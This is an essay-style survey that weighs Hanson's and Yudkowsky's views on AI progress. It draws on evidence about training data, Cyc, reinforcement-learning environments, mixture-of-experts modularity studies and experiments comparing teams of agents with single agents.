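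Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a direct test. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest collection came from a much larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program that picked out pages likely to improve a model. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7.

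These results are closer to Gundlach's than they seem, because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Both studies found modest gains from later design changes. The researchers also warn that later designs may have helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which small experiments cannot measure.

It is harder to say whether the data result supports Hanson. Training text is full of human knowledge, so it is content in his sense. But most of the newer collections are selected from the same web crawl, so the gain came largely from removing bad pages rather than adding knowledge. One general filtering program produced much of that gain. Filtering may also matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which not filtering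 at all worked best, given enough computation.

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, takes a similar view of 2022 to 2024 but thinks methods have begun to contribute more since then. Examples include a new form of attention from DeepSeek and a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training.

### How the predictions of 2008 turned out

Cyc is the clearest failure. By 2025, its staff had spent 40 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million on about 30 million rules. In *Cyc*, Liu finds no evidence that the system ever gained general intelligence. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) notes that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came.

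The method was slow. Producing 30 million rules took 2,000 person-years, or about 60 rules per person per working day. Even if each rule were worth ten fragments of text, Cyc would contain the equivalent of about 300 million fragments. The Reddit-based collection of 2019, which is small by current standards, has about 9 billion.

In a comment on Overcoming Bias, Hanson had predicted that AIs that could use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing, because Cyc was more structured and easier to parse. Another commenter asked whether AI might skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web. Language models did almost exactly that, learning from messy text without needing to import Cyc's knowledge.

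Cyc had some practical successes. Stanford Magazine's *He taught AI the facts of life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that sought its help, and quotes Guha on techniques for organising knowledge that later software adopted. Shortly before his death, Lenat argued for combining language models with a system like Cyc. Marcus, who has long wanted to join neural networks to explicit reasoning, credits Lenat in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* with being the first to try really hard to make such reasoning work. None of this makes the prediction correct, but it is a reason not to treat Cyc as worthless.

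Yudkowsky was less accurate about whether AI projects would share their work. He expected AIs to have such different designs that an improvement to one would rarely help another. He thought even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concept of an apple, so they could not easily exchange thoughts about apples. Hanson expected AI to settle on standard designs, as most technologies do after an early period of variety.

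*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Hanson the clear winner on how easily AI systems can share advances. Transformers now handle text, speech and images, so a better transformer can help with all of them. Engineers routinely use what one network has learned as the starting point for another. They can also average the parameters of two image generators that began from the same model and get a sensible mixture. But sharing became easy largely because one general design worked so well on so many subjects, which Hanson had not expected.

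One general model has replaced many special programs, which favours Hanson's critics, since he had expected broad ability to require a great many separately built tools. Yudkowsky argued in the original debate that it would be hard to build a machine with human-like skill at biology research alone, just as an economy could not learn to make only toasters, because a mind able to do that job could learn many others. Language models have mostly developed this way, with one model that writes programs, translates and answers legal questions.

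*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson's view that progress would come from many insights rather than a few. It cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. Gundlach's results make this conclusion less certain, because a single design accounts for most of the efficiency gains they could explain. The small improvements may still have been necessary to turn an efficient design into a useful product.

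### Practice environments as content

Developers' work since 2024 provides a stronger defence of Hanson's view. After a language model has learned from text, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of this happens in practice environments, often called gyms, where a program can check the answer. For instance, a model might have to repair software until it passes a set of tests.

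Training after the first stage has produced large gains without requiring a new network architecture. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its leading models improved for 18 months entirely through this later training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason before answering had about the same effect as using ten times as much computation in the first stage.

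A defender of modules can argue that the general learning method only helps with a subject once someone has built a training environment for it, meaning tasks and a way to mark them. Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check. Every further field, such as accounting or contract law, needs its own environments, and people must find out what good work looks like there. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments. On this view, building them is the patient, field-by-field work that Hanson thought intelligence would require, though he expected people to write modules by hand.

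Patel (2026) argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* that if intelligence means learning a subject from few examples, it is not clear that models have become much more intelligent in recent years. Developers may instead have trained them on examples from many more subjects.

The models' abilities fit this account. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the publication *Transformer*, credits practice on tasks with checkable answers with much of the recent progress in reasoning, programming and using computers. The same models have more difficulty with open-ended tasks, where it is unclear what to reward. The article also describes transformers that learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, although their internal map of the city contained impossible routes. Evidently, a model can excel at a task it has practised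 without learning what a person would learn from it.

A good answer to part of this argument is that the environments refine skills that a general learner has already begun to acquire. Practice works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise training has nothing to strengthen. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts, while one that solves it once in a million attempts has a 0.01 per cent chance. Beren points out that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because they had become good enough to succeed sometimes. They gained that initial ability from general training on text.

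### Whether skills carry over

How strongly this supports Hanson depends on how much practice in one field improves performance in others. Suppose an economy has 1,000 kinds of job. If practice helps only with the job practised, developers need 1,000 sets of environments, and progress will resemble the thousands of separate improvements Hanson describes. If each set also helps with 19 related jobs, 50 well-chosen sets could be enough. If practice at mathematics and programming improves reasoning about everything, a handful might be enough.

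Nobody outside the companies knows which of these is closest to the truth. *We run out of data in 2028-2031* asks whether skills spread further as models grow and train on more varied material, or whether the effect is levelling off. Companies rarely disclose which tasks they trained their models on, so when a new model turns out to be good at tax law, outsiders cannot tell whether the skill carried over from training on programming or came from thousands of exercises in tax law. Forethought adds that there is no agreed public measure of how well such training carries over to unfamiliar tasks, although this may be its most important effect.

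A convincing experiment would train two copies of the same model, giving only one of them practice in several fields, and then test both in a field that neither had practised. Repeating it with larger models would show whether their skills transfer more widely. A general learning method does not necessarily produce general skills. AlphaZero's method worked for several board games, but what it learned about chess was no use in Go.

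Even if most jobs need their own training data, people may not have to produce it all. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI will need millions of worked examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow AI progress but probably not stop it from accelerating. If AIs can build their own training environments, intelligence might still consist of a great deal of content, but one general system could produce most of it.

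### Researchers who want a new architecture

Several well-known researchers think another large change of design is necessary. Yann LeCun said while he was Meta's chief AI scientist that nobody would reach human-level AI just by making language models larger. He favours JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts how that summary will change, without predicting every word or pixel. A robot using one version moved objects it had never seen before. LeCun wants to pair such a system with another that acts and learns from the consequences, so his proposal covers how the parts are organised as well as the learner's architecture.

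Others disagree about what is missing. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, raised more than $1 billion in 2026 for a company that hopes to reach superintelligence through trial and error, without imitating human data. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, wants to join language models to explicit graphs of concepts because he doubts that the models can invent anything truly new on their own. His company's program designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. But when two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them.

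Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. This suggests that informed people think another large gain is possible, and the companies have good reasons to look for one. It doesn't show that current designs have stopped improving, and the same article found little hard evidence that making them larger will stop working soon.

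A successor to the transformer might be hard to recognise, and a laboratory that tested it only at small scale might reasonably abandon it. If a design only matched the transformer in a small test, but its advantage grew as quickly with computation as the transformer's did, it would be about 2.4 times as efficient as the transformer with ten times the computation and nearly 90 times as efficient with 100,000 times as much.

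A new architecture would also need suitable training data. Systems that model the physical world would ideally learn from first-person video of ordinary activities. Such video is much scarcer than text, so companies have begun to pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

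## What more experts or more agents add to an AI system

Engineers can add parts to an AI system and see whether it becomes more intelligent, which nobody can do with a human brain. They can give a transformer more sub-networks that work in parallel, or run more copies of a model on the same task, while keeping the amount of computation the same. These experiments are close to the test Hanson proposed, in which researchers vary a system's design and measure how much difference it makes.

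### How a mixture of experts works

In each layer of an ordinary transformer, a small network processes every fragment of text after the attention step. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many of these small networks side by side, and each fragment goes to only a few of them. Engineers call the small networks experts, although nobody normally gives them subjects to be experts in. A further small network, the router, chooses among them:

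1. The router takes the list of numbers that represents a fragment and gives each expert a score.
2. The experts with the highest scores process the fragment. The others do nothing, so they cost no computation.
3. The layer multiplies each active expert's output by a weight based on its score and adds up the results.
4. In many designs, a shared expert also processes every fragment, whatever the router chooses.

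Suppose the router picks two experts, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Scaling the scores to add up to 1 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the first number is 8 in the first expert's output and 4 in the second's, the first number in the combined output is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.

Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model, so no person decides which expert handles what. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use of the experts, because otherwise the router may send nearly everything to a few of them.

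The activation ratio is the share of a layer's experts that process each fragment. If the router picks 4 of 64 experts and the layer also has one shared expert, the ratio is 5/65, or about 8 per cent.

Recent open models have similar ratios. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) studied Cohere's 2026 model Command A+. Each layer has 128 experts and uses 8 of them plus a shared one, or about 7 per cent. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier open model from Alibaba, also uses 8 out of 128. Command A+ has 32 layers, so it contains about 4,100 experts if each layer has its own set. That is roughly the number of modules Hanson would expect in a capable mind, but it supports his view only if the experts are modules.

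### More experts, more parameters or smaller experts

For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models to measure how much computation a mixture of experts saves over a dense model, an ordinary transformer that uses all its parameters for every fragment. They expressed the saving as a compute-equivalent gain for each mixture.

To check their conclusions, researchers trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, which uses 0.85 billion at a time, and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts scored slightly higher on average, 45.5 against 44.0, with less than a seventh of the computation.

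This is a large gain for one change to the learner's architecture, though much smaller than the estimated gain from the transformer itself. The mixture of experts also needs more memory, since the computer has to store nearly three times as many parameters. The dense model did better on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 48.0 to the mixture of experts' 35.7. But the mixture of experts did better on a test of competition mathematics, so we can't conclude that extra experts help with knowledge but not with reasoning.

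Three ways of enlarging such a model are easy to confuse. In a simplified example, the model starts with 64 experts of size 1, of which 4 are active, and the amount of computation stays the same.

| Change | Experts | Size of each | Active experts | Total size | Active size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 64 | 1 | 4 | 64 | 4 |
| More experts of the same size | 128 | 1 | 4 | 128 | 4 |
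| More but smaller experts | 128 | 0.5 | 8 | 64 | 4 |
| Same number of larger experts | 64 | 2 | 2 | 128 | 4 |

When Tian and colleagues increased the number of same-sized experts from 2 to 256, the models kept improving. The lowest activation ratio they tested, 0.8 per cent, gave the best result at every level of computation. But each new expert also added parameters, so this test can't show whether the number of experts or the total size was responsible.

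In another experiment, the number of experts increased from 64 to 512 while each one became smaller, so that the total size and computation stayed the same. The error fell at first and then rose. It was lowest with 384 experts, each about a sixth of the original size. When the router spread the work unevenly, fewer and larger experts worked better.

Tian and colleagues fitted a formula to these results that roughly estimates how much each change contributes. For a model trained with 10^22 operations and an activation ratio of 3.1 per cent, the formula gives a gain of about 5.3 over a dense model when the experts have their original size. Replacing them with six times as many experts, each a sixth as large, raises the gain by a bit less than 40 per cent, to about 7.2. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a large store of parameters and using only a small part of it at a time, rather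 than from dividing the store more finely.

### The best number of experts

Other teams seem to disagree about whether a model can have too many idle experts. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, ran 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent and concluded that a model works best when 20–43 per cent of its parameters are active, depending on its size. When they allowed for cost, the range fell to 5–9 per cent. Tian and colleagues had found no lower limit on the share of active parameters.

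The two results seem to conflict mostly because the teams kept different things fixed. Zhao and colleagues kept the total size the same, so a lower ratio meant that the model did less computation on each fragment, which eventually made it perform worse. When they kept the active part the same and added parameters, the error fell, as it did for Tian and colleagues.

Both teams also found a U-shaped curve when they divided the active part into more, smaller experts, but disagree about its lowest point. Zhao and colleagues put it at about 7 active experts, while the model that Tian and colleagues built from their own findings has 13.

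Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, looked for the best share of idle parameters at Amazon, using models with up to 79 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of computation, models with more idle parameters were always better within the range they tested. A best value appeared only when they took the hardware into account, because the chips have to store all the experts and pass fragments to one another. The design that looked best when only computation was counted had 98.5 per cent of its parameters idle, and it could not have finished its planned training in five days on four of Amazon's machines. A design with fewer idle parameters would reach a lower error on the same machines in that time. The best number of experts therefore depends partly on today's chips, and better connections between them would change it.

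A mathematical result from 2026 bears on an older problem, that a mind with more tools finds it harder to choose the right ones. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, proved limits on the error of a simplified mixture of experts. In this analysis, the error can fall through a larger active part or through more experts, depending on which is holding the model back. The cost of choosing *k* experts out of *M* is proportional to:

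*k* × (1 + ln(*M*/*k*))

With 4 active experts out of 64, this comes to about 15, and with 4 out of 512 it comes to about 23. The number of possible sets of four rises from about 635,000 to 2.8 billion, but the difficulty of choosing rises by only about half. If something similar is true of minds, a large collection of tools need not be much harder to manage than a small one. But the formula describes the worst case and doesn't show whether training will find a good way to choose.

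### Whether experts are modules

A module has to be easy to switch off and do a limited kind of work. An expert is easy to switch off, but the router could be dividing the text among experts in ways that have nothing to do with subjects or skills.

Salomone and colleagues tested this on Command A+. They recorded which experts the router favoured for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, computer code and general reasoning, and chose a family of 16 experts for each. Before switching anything off, they wrote down two conditions for counting a family as a module. Switching it off had to harm performance on its own subject clearly more than switching off 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it harmed performance on any related subject.

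| Family | Rise in error on its own subject | Rise needed to beat random experts | Largest rise on a related subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| Computer code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

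A rise of 1.80 is large. The model's uncertainty about the next fragment of Arabic was equivalent to a choice among about 8 equally likely options before the change and about 49 after it.

Only the Arabic family passed once the researchers allowed for measurement error. Spanish and mathematics passed on the raw figures, but the result for mathematics depended on the test. When the researchers counted correct answers instead, switching off the mathematics family lowered scores by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and 11 on a general test. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the figures are rough.

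Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic is easy to separate because it has its own script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share many calculations. That is plausible, but the method may also have hidden some specialisation. The researchers appear to have switched off the experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in the next, so a family chosen this way could mix real specialists with experts that do something else.

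Han and colleagues found groups of neurons that specialise in kinds of reasoning, which is compatible with these results. Each expert contains many neurons, and the ones that matter for arithmetic could be scattered across dozens of experts. Language models would then have specialised parts that don't correspond to individual experts. Either way, the number of experts is not a count of a model's modules, and the gains from adding experts are not direct evidence that more modules make a system more capable.

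### Would better specialisation help?

People have built neural networks out of separate modules for decades. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a designer's choices about how to divide the data, connect the modules, build them and combine their results. They point out that dividing a problem sensibly is usually difficult because people tend to use neural networks for problems they don't understand well. A mixture of experts avoids this difficulty by learning the division during training.

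Training does not always divide the work well among modules. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small networks on artificial tasks for which they knew the best division. Each task had between 2 and 32 rules, and each example came with a label for the rule that applied. If the rules were addition and multiplication, for instance, the numbers 1 and 2 should produce 3 under addition and 2 under multiplication. Each modular network had one module for each rule.

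In one version, the researchers sent each rule's examples to its own module, so the specialisation was perfect. These networks usually did best, especially when there were many rules. In another version, the networks had to learn the division during training, and they did only slightly better than networks with no modules. Some of their modules went unused while others handled several rules, and this became more common with more rules. Even when the part that chose a module received only the label, training did not produce the perfect division.

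Training therefore failed to find a specialisation that would have helped the networks. This counts against the expectation that a general learner will find a good arrangement by itself. The result is weak evidence about modern language models, though, because the networks were tiny and Mittal and colleagues did not use the penalties for uneven use that developers now add. Real subjects also overlap far more than these rules did, so there may be no perfect way to divide them.

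More recently, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, gave language models' experts their roles in advance. They started with two small models that other teams had already trained, made four copies of each layer, and assigned the copies roles modelled on human brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each fragment of text to one copy.

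Training had three stages. First, each copy learned only from sentences that suited its role, taken from 3,055 worked examples that another AI model had labelled. Then the router learned from the same examples which copy to choose. Finally, the whole system learned from 939,000 general examples without labels. The copies kept their roles through this last stage, even though it made up most of the training.

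For comparison, the researchers trained a version with the same four copies but random labels in the first stage, and a version with no copies at all. The average scores on a set of reasoning tests were close:

| Starting model | No copies | Four copies with random roles | Four copies with brain-like roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 37.7 | 37.6 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8 | 33.6 | 36.3 |

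The version with brain-like roles scored 1.1 points higher than the version with random roles in one model and 2.7 points higher in the other. Both versions had the same parts and the same training text, so this is good evidence for the view that intelligence lies in organisation. But the brain-like version beat the version with no copies by only 1.0 and 0.5 points, even though it had four times as many of most of the model's parameters. In Llama, the version with random roles did worse than the version with no copies.

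The model depended on the experts' separate roles. It did much worse at mathematics without the logic expert and slightly better without the social expert. Without the language expert, most of its scores fell to about the level of guessing. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), the version published for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, extends the method to a model with 3 billion parameters and concludes more cautiously that it matches or beats comparable models. All of these models are very small by current standards, and they had acquired most of their abilities before they were divided into experts, so the experiment can't show whether a large model would benefit from having separate roles from the beginning.

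### Teams of agents

Developers also combine whole models. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a series of steps, using tools such as a web browser and responding to the results. A team of agents can divide up a job, check each other's work or try several approaches at once. Teams are a convenient way to test the organisation view because every agent can be a copy of the same model, so only the way they work together has to change.

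Teams usually use much more computation than a single agent, so comparing their results is misleading unless both get the same amount. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving them all the same instructions, tools and amount of computation. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the system combined their results. In centralised teams, a manager handed out work and checked it. In decentralised teams, the agents talked to each other directly, and hybrid teams had both a manager and direct contact between agents. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task.

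On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate pieces, centralised teams scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. This fits Simon's account of problem solving, in which splitting up a problem saves effort only if the pieces can be solved more or less separately.

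Mistakes also spread less in centralised teams, probably because the manager caught some of them. By the study's measure, centralised teams multiplied errors by a factor of 4.4, and independent teams by 17.2.

These differences are large enough to matter, but they don't clearly refute Hanson. The best team performed less than twice as well as a single agent. The worst performed less than a third as well, but Hanson could reasonably reply that it isn't sensible to give a task with closely connected steps to agents that never communicate.

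Kim and colleagues also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of a task correctly. If this is right, teams will help less as models improve. However, Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the statistical effect behind this rule disappears after a standard correction for related results. The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 new cases, but each prediction concerned the best of the four kinds of team, and each case had only 20 tasks.

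Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer service, after publishing their plan. They compared a single agent with a team of three. In the team, one agent talked to the customer, one used the database and one gave advice on company policy. Over about 7,950 conversations, with a limit on how much text each team could write, the teams scored an average of 28 percentage points lower than the single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no limit, the team at best matched the single agent while writing 5.5 times as much.

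One flaw in this result makes teams look worse than they should. The agent that gave the orders had no description of the database tools, and the database agent made only about a quarter of the changes exactly as ordered. A better-designed team might have done well. But simple arrangements also did better in other comparisons that Yang and Shi review. In one, a single agent was the best or joint best at every budget except the smallest. In another, teams designed by a computer mostly did worse than asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer, even though some of those teams cost up to ten times as much.

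### How many agents to use

Each agent added to a team tends to help less than the one before. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built software for the web, adding a few more reduced the amount of text each one had to process. Beyond a certain number, those savings shrank while the total amount of text processed kept growing. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, compares this kind of waste to overstaffing in a company, since every new agent needs a description of its role, messages to keep it up to date and a way to settle disagreements. It adds that reorganising a team often saves more than making each agent more efficient.

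Different agents may be more useful than extra copies of the same one. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that major discoveries will come from diverse teams of AI agents, not from one superintelligent agent. A diverse group considers more possibilities and is less likely to settle too early on a wrong answer. Their example is the long dispute over stomach ulcers, which most researchers blamed on excess acid. Work on the correct explanation, a bacterial infection, nearly stopped, but a few people who still disagreed with the majority kept it going.

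Part of their argument is clearly right, because a second agent adds nothing if it always fails on the same problems as the first. Agents that are copies of one model probably share many blind spots, which may be one reason the teams in these experiments often disappointed. But Singer and Garzino Demo rely on mathematical models and the history of human science, and they have not tested diverse AI teams against a single agent with the same budget.

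The most impressive achievement by a large team also lacks such a comparison. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mathematics suits large teams unusually well because a computer can check each proof, which can keep mistakes from spreading between agents.

Large numbers of agents can also succeed without teamwork. If 10,000 agents worked alone and each had a one in 10,000 chance of finding the solution, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. To find out what working together added, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to 10,000 agents that could not communicate, and to a much smaller team with the same total computation. Using so many agents did at least save time. If all 10,000 worked throughout, a single agent running at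 the same speed would have needed about 100 years to do as much work.
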